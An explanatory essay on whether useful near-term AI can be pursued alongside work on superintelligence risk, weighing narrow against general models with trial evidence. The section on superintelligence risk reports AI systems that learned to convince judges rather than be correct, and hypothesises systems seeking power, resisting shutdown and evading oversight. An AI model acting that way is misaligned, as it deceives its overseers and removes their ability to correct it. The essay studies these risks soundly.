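# Can near-term beneficial AI be pursued alongside work on superintelligence risk?

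## What does it mean to pursue both?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people need intelligence for, such as reading an X-ray or writing a program. People who want AI to turn out well disagree about where effort should go. Some want useful results soon, such as earlier diagnosis, safer cars and faster science. Others worry that future machines, far more capable than any person, could escape human control. It is easy to want both the benefits and the protection, but harder to say whether people can work towards both without one effort damaging the other. The answer depends partly on what the terms mean.

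### The kinds of system

Narrow AI does one kind of job. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. A general-purpose model can do many tasks because its developers trained it on broad data. The large language models behind ChatGPT can translate, draft contracts and write code.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers keep changing. In 2026 it includes the OpenAI models that constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists that work among the things AI can already do at high cost and may soon do cheaply.

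An agent pursues a goal over many steps without asking a person to approve each one. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, edits a program's files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. The same language model can power a chatbot or, given tools and permissions, work as an agent.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. There is no agreed example of AGI, partly because people define it differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for governments, use the term for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues set a lower bar, roughly the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. Another definition, common in expert surveys according to *Artificial General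 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), is a system that could do most jobs as well as a typical worker. Two people can therefore agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. None exists. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, does not qualify because it is superhuman in only one domain. Genewein and colleagues use a very demanding standard, under which a superintelligence would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. They add that even this machine would face limits from physics and the theory of computation, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or restore the climate. Their warning matters because people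 on several sides of the debate speak of superintelligence as if it were all-powerful.

### The case for superintelligence risk

Superintelligence risk is the possibility that superintelligence kills or permanently disempowers humanity, by its own action or because someone misuses it. Its own action is a danger partly because it could be hard to oversee. People supervise a system by understanding what it does, and a system more capable than every expert could form plans that no expert can check, or get round attempts to stop it. This would matter little if it had the right goals, but developers do not write goals into a modern model line by line. They reward behaviour and hope that the intended goal results. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this fails. The reward may track a stand-in for the real aim. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human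 judges that they were correct, but no better at being correct. The system may also draw the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Resources, survival and self-improvement help with almost any goal, so a capable system with a mistaken goal would have an incentive to pursue them and resist shutdown, even without malice or consciousness. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) calls this idea by its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis.

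Philosophers have attacked the step about power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reviews the leading informal and mathematical defences of the thesis and concludes that none establishes it in a form strong enough to support the fear of catastrophe. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), critics have shown that the thesis lacks a satisfactory general proof, but they have not refuted it. The argument also needs two further premises: that developers cannot reliably remove the tendency before release, and that a superhuman system seeking power would do catastrophic harm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) still quotes Rose Hadshar's 2023 verdict that extreme confidence is hard to justify in either direction. That seems a fair reading of the philosophical arguments. It leaves a risk that is hard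 to measure and hard to dismiss, and therefore difficult to weigh against benefits people can point to.

### How the camps formed

Hopes and fears about superintelligence both go back to the same paper, I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a British mathematician who had worked on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought that human survival depended on building the machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

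Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made that proviso the main subject of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that such a machine would be hard to control, and called existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of creating one. Meanwhile, companies and public bodies were using much simpler systems, and other researchers were documenting biased decisions and losses of privacy. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the consolidation of AI safety and AI ethics as fields to the mid-2010s. AI ethics in this sense deals with the harm AI already does. Building better diagnostic tools is a different cause, although both concern today's AI and debaters often lump them together.

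The dispute became public in 2023. In March an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, complained that science fiction was being presented as science and wanted attention on current problems. Later that month many leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In late June the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called existential-risk narratives fearmongering and suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine benefited technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

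Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Matthew Connelly, who was then running it, replied within a month in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They found it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, and asked why anyone should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Their more serious objection was that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers had warned that cold could make its seals fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the figure nearer 1 in 100. Price and Connelly suggested holding threats to the whole species to a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation,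 which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. They argued that no journal's editors had the expertise to declare that AI met that standard.

The reply is convincing about whether to take the danger seriously, but it offers much less guidance on what to do next. Pursuing both goals takes staff and funding as well as concern, and Price (2024), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a later version of the same argument, grants that time and money are finite. Price argues that a joined-up approach wastes less of both. That may be true, but it is a claim about budgets and institutions, which the shuttle analogy cannot prove. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article for *TIME*, argued from the other direction that doomsday risk is no reason to stop discussing present harms.

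### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

People usually describe this dispute as one between the near term and the long term. Three years before the *Nature* editorial, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) showed in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that these labels conflate four different things. The first is capability, or whether the concern is about today's systems or much more advanced ones. The second is impact, or how far into the future the effects on society reach. The third is certainty, or how well anyone understands the problem, and the fourth is extremity, or how large the effects might be. Each is a matter of degree, and a problem can be near-term on one scale and long-term on another.

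Their own example is injustice from algorithms already in use. Suppose a bank's scoring software turns down sound borrowers from poor districts. The problem is near-term in capability, because the software is ordinary, and fairly certain, because an auditor can count the refusals. But its impact is long-term, because families who cannot buy a house have less to leave their children, and the gap may outlast the software by generations. A similar case is passive loss of control, Bengio and colleagues' term for people relying on AI for so many important decisions that human control wears away. This could happen without AI rebelling or being superintelligent, yet the result could be extreme.

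The labels are also misleading about dates. Superintelligence would be far more capable than today's AI, but it might still arrive soon. Genewein and colleagues describe human-level AGI as a target for the coming decade at many of the largest AI organisations, and do not rule out that progress will then continue to accelerate. Calling work on superintelligence risk "long-term" assumes that superintelligence is far off, which many of the people doing that work don't believe.

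Opponents have talked past each other for this reason. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides actually disagreed about how important and feasible it is to work on the problem in advance. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, questioned the feasibility when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Some disagreements are moral, and forecasts cannot settle them. For example, a person who believes that the worst-off have first claim on help may choose to work on today's injustices whatever the timetable for AGI.

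A near-term application is a use of AI that works now or needs only modest further development. Near-term applications, present harms and superintelligence risk are separate topics, and someone can work on any one of them without taking a view on the other two.

### What could make the aims conflict

The two aims could conflict if the cures and discoveries that people hope for require superintelligence, because then nobody could have them without building it, however large the budgets. The conflict largely disappears if systems like AlphaFold can deliver most of these benefits.

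Work on near-term beneficial AI and work on superintelligence risk could also compete for public attention, money, skilled people and politicians' time. Critics of AI safety often raise these concerns together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) summarises their "distraction argument" as the claim that a focus on improbable catastrophes diverts talent, funding and attention from harms that are already happening. But competition may be weaker for some resources than for others. A donor with no interest in medical software may fund risk research with money that would never have gone to hospitals, whereas a legislature has a limited number of days to divide between the two. A finding about newspaper coverage is therefore weak evidence about grants, and findings about either can't show whether discovering a cancer drug requires superintelligence.

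For resources, economics supplies a useful vocabulary. Crowding out is a gain for one aim that causes a loss for the other because both draw on the same limited supply. The aims are independent if a gain for one leaves the other unchanged, and they are complements if progress on one makes progress on the other easier. Suppose that spending on superintelligence risk rises by $100 million, and that any change in spending on applications is a result of that rise:

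| Risk budget | Applications budget | Both together | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +$100 million | −$30 million | +$70 million | Crowding out |
| +$100 million | no change | +$100 million | Independence |
| +$100 million | +$20 million | +$120 million | Complements |

In the top row, applications lose 30 cents for every dollar that risk work gains. The other 70 cents comes from somewhere else, so even real crowding out can be far from one-for-one. The loss also does not prove that the spending was a mistake, since $100 million of protection might be worth more than $30 million of applications.

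Budgets alone cannot show whether the condition about cause is met, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes directly. If the applications budget would have grown by $50 million without risk work and instead grew by $20 million, risk work has cost applications $30 million, even though the accounts show both budgets rising. Excitement about AI could also raise both budgets at once without either kind of work helping the other.

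Funding is also only a proxy for results. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) argues that it is a mistake to treat the two sets of issues as disconnected. Some of the same research could help with both. A method for catching models that have learned to sound right instead of being right would help people who fear superintelligence as well as a hospital choosing diagnostic software. The hospital's patients could be better off overall even if its AI budget shrank in the year the method was invented.

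## Do the benefits of AI depend on superintelligence?

Many people who fear superintelligence are enthusiastic about AI in hospitals, schools and laboratories, and they see no contradiction in that. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the benefits people want from AI come from specific tasks, such as finding tumours or teaching fractions.
2. Specialised systems, or general-purpose models of modest ability, can do those tasks.
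3. Where a benefit is slow to arrive, the usual bottleneck is deployment, meaning the work of getting a system into regular use, and more intelligence would not remove it.
4. So people can have most of the benefits without superintelligence.

If regulators, budgets and habits determine how quickly AI is deployed, superintelligence would not bring the benefits much sooner. The premise about deployment therefore answers the objection that, even if modest systems can do the work, superintelligence would do it faster.

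"Most" could refer to the number of benefits or to their total value. If modest AI can do nine useful jobs out of ten and the tenth is a treatment for ageing, the tenth might be worth more than the other nine together. The premise about systems also covers both narrow and general-purpose AI. A mammogram reader can only read mammograms, whereas a general-purpose model that tutors children can do many other things, and people worry about its successors, so success with one kind is weak evidence about the other.

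### Who makes the argument

The best-known version accompanies the *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. It has 134,015 signatures, according to the institute's list of open letters. The statement mentions benefits only in its preamble, which says that innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), collects stronger claims from signatories. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and thought that controllable tools could deliver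 AI's benefits more reliably. These endorsements are a few lines long and offer no evidence.

The signatories don't all agree either. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said in the same release that frontier systems could unlock solutions to major global challenges, and discussed how to advance towards superintelligence safely. The institute's definitions of superintelligence also vary. Its statement describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release says "most". A model that beat everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks would be a forbidden superintelligence under the press release's definition but a permitted tool under the statement's. Some of the most useful future systems might fall in that gap, so the claim that nobody needs superintelligence is much bolder under the press release's definition.

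Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make the technical case for specialised systems in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. One co-author is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. They argue that even people lack general intelligence. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player of all time, yet ordinary computer programs beat him easily. In their view, he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. AI can be useful without being general, just as people are. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that a goal as contested as AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals.

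The mathematical part of the case is the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, no learning or search method beats any other on average across every possible problem. For example, a program might see the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s, say 00, and have to guess the last. If all strings are equally likely, 000 turns up as often as 001, so either guess is right half the time. The program can do better only by assuming something about the strings it will see, and an assumption that helps with some strings hurts with others. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a system should commit to a kind of problem and exploit its structure.

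They add that energy is finite, so a system that spreads it over more tasks has less for each. Training one model on several tasks can also cause "negative transfer", in which the tasks require conflicting changes to the model's internal settings and performance falls. They therefore doubt that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would fold proteins as well as a system specialized for them.

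In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft AI, proposes systems that aim at superhuman skill in particular domains, with limits on their autonomy. He hopes they will provide almost all the benefits of AI while avoiding the most extreme risks. His main example is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that solved 85% of the notoriously hard cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* sets its readers, compared with about 20% for doctors. A system that was superhuman only at medicine would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense, just as AlphaGo is not, so his proposal is in effect an argument for doing without one. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft would put human control first, even if that means giving up maximum capability.

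### The case that deployment is the bottleneck

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor care less about which kind of system does the work. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, calls AI "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. First researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Then companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compares this with the electrification of factories. Early owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. Productivity rose much later, once they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged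 the building.

Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explains that the forecast does not depend on AI progress stalling. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, and many of the limits on deployment lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the consequences of the delay are well known. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between giving people access to AI capabilities and getting them to use those capabilities. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

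That figure is from 2025 and is already old. The theory behind it has held up better, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that makes AI better. Narayanan (2026) repeats the condition in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, saying that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity of that kind.

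Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, expects AI to be able to take over less than 5% of work entirely in the next ten years. In a July 2026 essay, which appeared in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), he recalls that the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95% accurate in 1997, but that consumers got almost nothing from the technology for the next two decades because of a corporate takeover, a poor choice of market and incompatible software. But 95% accuracy also means one wrong word in twenty, and anyone who has to correct every other sentence may prefer to type, so the technology needed to become more accurate as well as better managed.

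Acemoglu proposes "pro-worker" AI, which helps employees do more instead of replacing them. In *Pourquoi nous devons cesser de parler d’intelligence artificielle générale*, the French version of an August commentary in *Nature*, Acemoglu (2026) gives the example of a teaching tool that could find out where each pupil is struggling and leave the teacher to help. He expects such tools to spread the gains more widely than automation does and to raise productivity faster. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) blame the shortage of such tools on market failures, including misaligned incentives and a widespread ideology in favour of automation. The economist Joshua Gans is unconvinced, and AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) uses his critique to argue that millions of business decisions determine what a technology does to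 jobs, and that no plan from Washington can steer them neatly. This is an objection to the policy, and the tools could still work without superintelligence even if governments proved bad at encouraging them.

Acemoglu also conceded to Fortune (2026) that really huge productivity gains from automation would need something close to AGI. His argument therefore covers the benefits of helping people work, but not what an economy might gain if machines did most of the work themselves. He has also signed "We Must Act Now", a statement by economists and technologists. According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), it warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. Signing a statement about what may happen is compatible with expecting slow change, but it does suggest that he is not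 certain of the 5% figure.

### How well narrow systems work

People who argue for specialised AI often cite AlphaFold, with good reason. In 2020 Google DeepMind entered it in a blind competition to predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Jumper and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that its median backbone error across 87 test domains was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. But AlphaFold learned from a public archive of structures that experimenters had spent half a century collecting, and most sciences have nothing comparable. Even when a protein's structure is known, chemists developing a drug still have to find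 a molecule that fits it, and doctors have to test that molecule.

Evidence from patients is rarer. The best comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Investigators randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening in which an AI system scored each scan for risk, so that one radiologist could read the low-risk scans and two the rest. The main measure was the number of "interval" cancers, which are found between screenings and often grow fast. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but chance could explain a difference of that size, so the trial could show only that AI was no worse. Screening with AI caught 81% of cancers, compared with 74% without it, raised no more false alarms, and cut the number of readings by 44%.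 The trial does not show whether fewer women died, and it tested one product in one country. Still, a program with a single skill provided a benefit that many health services want.

Driving is harder, but it is still a single task. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, found that its taxis had 82% fewer crashes that caused injury than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, up to June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), an article in *Fortune*. Waymo made the comparison itself, and nobody randomly assigned journeys to its taxis or to human drivers, so the choice of benchmark could change the figure, but a gap that wide over that distance is unlikely to be due to chance.

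Waymo also shows that some bottlenecks people attribute to deployment are really shortages of reliability or common sense, which better AI could relieve. *Prospect* magazine reports that Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the slow arrival of self-driving cars to the number of unusual situations on real roads. It also cites hospital software for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, that failed once doctors relied on it. Both count as deployment problems, but in both the machine was not good enough. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get round the highway patrol cars holding back the traffic. A more perceptive driver would have understood what the patrol cars were for. AI would not have to be superintelligent to understand this, since ordinary human drivers do.

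### Why general-purpose models took over

Much of the industry has abandoned specialist systems, which counts against the case for them. Companies once built separate programs to translate, summarise and classify text. Now one large language model does all three, and it often outperforms a program designed for just one of them. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 90.2% on a standard set of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, with carefully designed prompts but no medical retraining. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5%.

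One reason is that skills transfer between tasks. To predict the next word in millions of varied documents, a model has to learn grammar, facts and some patterns of reasoning, and these are useful almost everywhere. A model that has learned to follow an argument in a legal judgment needs fewer examples to learn to follow one in a medical report. This helps most with rare tasks, for which nobody has enough data to train a specialized model.

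The other reason is cost. If a specialised model costs $2 million to build and a general one costs $1 billion, the specialised model is 500 times cheaper for one task. But the developer of the general model pays for training only once, so the cost per task is the same at 500 tasks, and at 5,000 it is $200,000, a tenth of the specialised model's. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a fixed budget achieves more when spent on one task, but a model with thousands of uses attracts a much bigger budget.

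This also weakens the argument from the "no free lunch" theorem. The theorem averages over every possible problem, including predicting strings of random digits, which nobody would want to do. The problems people care about have a lot in common, because they arise in the same physical world and people describe them in the same languages. A method can therefore do better than its rivals on all of those problems while doing worse on problems that never come up. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. They also note that some large models route each query to a specialised part of the model, and they count this as a victory for specialisation. They may be right about the engineering, but a hospital that buys such a model has still bought a general-purpose model, and anyone worried about what it could do has to consider all its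 parts.

MAI-DxO has the same problem as an example. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) explains that it makes a general-purpose model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests and challenge each other. Its best results came with OpenAI's o3. The 21 doctors in the comparison had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, so their 20% is lower than they would manage in a clinic. Suleyman is therefore presenting a general model doing a medical job as a step towards medical superintelligence. His list of hoped-for applications also begins with a very general one, a companion that helps everyone learn, work and feel supported.

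The target that Goldfeder and colleagues set fits poorly with the hope that specialisation will make superintelligence unnecessary. Their "superhuman adaptable intelligence" could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and at useful tasks people can't do. They imagine a variety of models and modules rather than one giant model, and measure success by how fast the system learns. If such a system learned fast enough, it would soon meet the usual definition of superintelligence. So although their paper is good evidence that a protein predictor doesn't need unrelated skills such as doing laundry, it gives little reason to think the field can stop short of superhuman ability across the board.

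Narrow AI systems remain in use where a task is valuable enough to justify building a model for it and where speed, cost or proof of safety matters more than versatility. For example, a self-driving car has to react in a fraction of a second, and a regulator can test a mammogram-reading system on mammograms. For other tasks, the realistic alternative to superintelligence is usually a general-purpose model with about today's level of ability.

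### How well today's general models work

Three randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026 had different results. In Sierra Leone, teachers led pupils through eight weeks of work with a tutor built on Google's Gemini. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) reports that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than a year of typical progress there. That would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The strongest pupils gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and the rest.

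*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the Khan Academy learning site with an AI tutor. Pupils seldom opened the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from the site alone. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same courses at a US university, taught by 30 instructors, with and without access to an AI tutor. Access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 36th percentile. Students may have let the tutor do their thinking for them, though lower grades alone are not proof of that.

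The trials differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but their pattern fits the view that the arrangements around a tutor matter a great deal, since the clear success was the trial in which teachers ran the sessions. A superintelligent tutor would not have helped the Tennessee pupils who never clicked on it. More pupils might have clicked on such a tutor, but it might also have been even better at doing the university students' homework for them.

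Medicine offers a similar contrast. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of a medical problem and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever that person would normally use, such as a search engine. The models on their own named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the control group. Model users left out important details when describing the problem and did not always pick the right suggestion from the reply.

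Professionals have had more success. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examined 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an assistant built on an OpenAI model. The assistant read the notes during the visit and interrupted only when it found a likely mistake. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients did not report a significantly better recovery, so the study did not show that fewer errors led to better health. Both studies used models that are now well behind the frontier, and today's would probably ask better questions. Even so, the same sort of model that failed with the public worked in clinics that had redesigned their routine around it.

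Calculations in theoretical physics don't involve dealing with patients or students. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, each with a definite answer. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model reached the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost below $3 each. Several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. A physicist can use such results right away. But somebody had already chosen the problems and stated them precisely, which is a large part of research.

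### The case that the largest gains need more

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that a list of specific tasks leaves out the largest benefits of AI. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and exists in millions of copies. He calls it a country of geniuses in a data centre. He predicts that it could achieve in five to ten years the progress biologists would otherwise make in 50 to 100, including preventing nearly all infectious disease, eliminating most cancer and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), his essay on the dangers, describes powerful AI in the same way.

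Amodei wants AI to be general because the task is often unknown until someone has done it. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but about 25 years passed before anyone realised that it could edit genes. Nobody could have commissioned a narrow model for that, because the discovery was recognising that the task existed. Amodei thinks that a few discoveries of this kind drive most progress in biology, and that AI could make them ten times as frequent if it did a biologist's whole job, including planning experiments and inventing methods.

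Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, link to Amodei's essay when they criticise AI executives for assuming that superintelligence will remove all bottlenecks. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who discusses slow experiments, missing data and human institutions at length, and allows years for progress that intelligence alone might make in days. He and Kapoor et al. actually disagree about how much intelligence can reduce the bottlenecks.

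Clinical trials illustrate the disagreement. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4. Even a superintelligence that discovered the drug instantly would only reduce the total to 8 years, saving a third of the time. On these figures, Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right.

Amodei replies that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial that compares two groups needs about 16/*d*² patients in each, where *d* is the drug's effect in standard deviations. Doubling the effect from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the requirement from 400 patients per group to 100. A better drug therefore needs a smaller trial, which can finish sooner, and fewer failures along the way would save more time. This reasoning is sound, but it applies less to slow diseases and rare side effects.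 A treatment meant to prevent dementia for 20 years, for example, takes a long time to prove however well it works. Kapoor and colleagues would rather address the bottleneck directly, for instance by finding out what hinders testing drugs in computer simulations. Such reforms would speed up cures whether or not AI improved.

Mathematics is the nearest thing to a test of Amodei's prediction, because progress there sped up in 2026 much as he expects it to in biology. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months during a wave of AI results, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal version of Claude, its general-purpose model, found the core of a new algorithm for the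 logic problem 3-SAT with no human input. The algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI also refuted it, with a computer-checked proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis. Those results have now lost that support.

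The results count against the view that AI will only ever speed up routine work. Mathematicians had written the questions down long ago, but answering them took new ideas, so specifying a task in advance mattered less than Amodei's CRISPR example implies. The results also count against the claim that narrow AI is enough for everything, because a general-purpose model did work that specialists of every kind had failed to do.

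These results do not show that anyone needs superintelligence, because the systems that produced them are not superintelligent. In the first tests by Kapoor and colleagues, frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between tasks whose success is easy to check and those where it isn't. A model can try a thousand proofs and discard the bad ones at once because a computer can verify each step, but nobody can try a thousand cancer drugs on patients that way. Mathematics also has almost no deployment stage, so Narayanan and Kapoor should expect fast progress there too. Whether biology will progress in the same way depends on how much of it can become as easy to check as a proof.

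### Which benefits need which systems

Narrow AI is enough when people can define the task, have plenty of examples or a good simulator, and value the result enough to pay for a dedicated system. Predicting protein structures, screening for breast cancer and driving all meet these conditions, so none of them requires superintelligence. Narrow systems already do the first two.

Today's general-purpose models are the better choice when a task depends on language, varies from case to case or is too rare to support its own model. Such tasks include tutoring, support for clinicians and much scientific calculation. The models are capable enough for large gains, but trials in schools and clinics suggest that people will get those gains only if they reorganise their work around the models. The range of such tasks is growing quickly, and in 2026 it came to include some of the best-known open problems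 in mathematics.

Most of the benefits Amodei lists, such as ending most cancer or greatly slowing ageing, may well need more than today's AI. So may the huge gains from automation that Acemoglu thinks would take something close to AGI. But AI could go far beyond present systems without being superintelligent. An agent that could run a good biology laboratory, for example, would still fall a long way short of outperforming tens of thousands of coordinated experts, the standard Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence. The millions of genius-level AI copies Amodei imagines might meet that standard together, even if no single copy did, but nobody has shown that biology needs so many of them or that they would succeed. Supporting a ban on superintelligence therefore doesn't require giving up early diagnosis, safer roads or better teaching, though it would be a real gamble for someone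 whose main hope is to escape ageing.

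## Can useful tools be kept apart from superintelligence?

A ban on superintelligence would spare useful tools only if engineers could build those tools without building superintelligence, and lawmakers could define the difference. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether the tools can be built separately. In September 2026, two members of the US Congress tried to write such a definition into law.

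### AI that only advises

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in 2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted to build a superintelligent agent with safe goals. He asked why the superintelligence had to be an agent. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, quotes his proposal at length and then argues against it.

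Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program isn't designed to make the driver take the route, so deceiving the driver would serve no purpose.

In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating the action that would best achieve some aim, given the data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely consequences, and leaves the choice to a person. He thought that nearly all software, and even AGI, could work as a tool. A chemist might ask such an AGI for a drug, read its reasoning and decide whether to make the compound.

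However, the chemist would have to be able to judge the answer. Stuart Armstrong, another AI risk researcher, pointed out that a summary might leave out a drawback that matters to people or make a bad plan look attractive. People also check a tool less as they come to trust it. A tool displays an action instead of carrying it out, but if these are separate steps, anyone who has the program can easily replace the first with the second.

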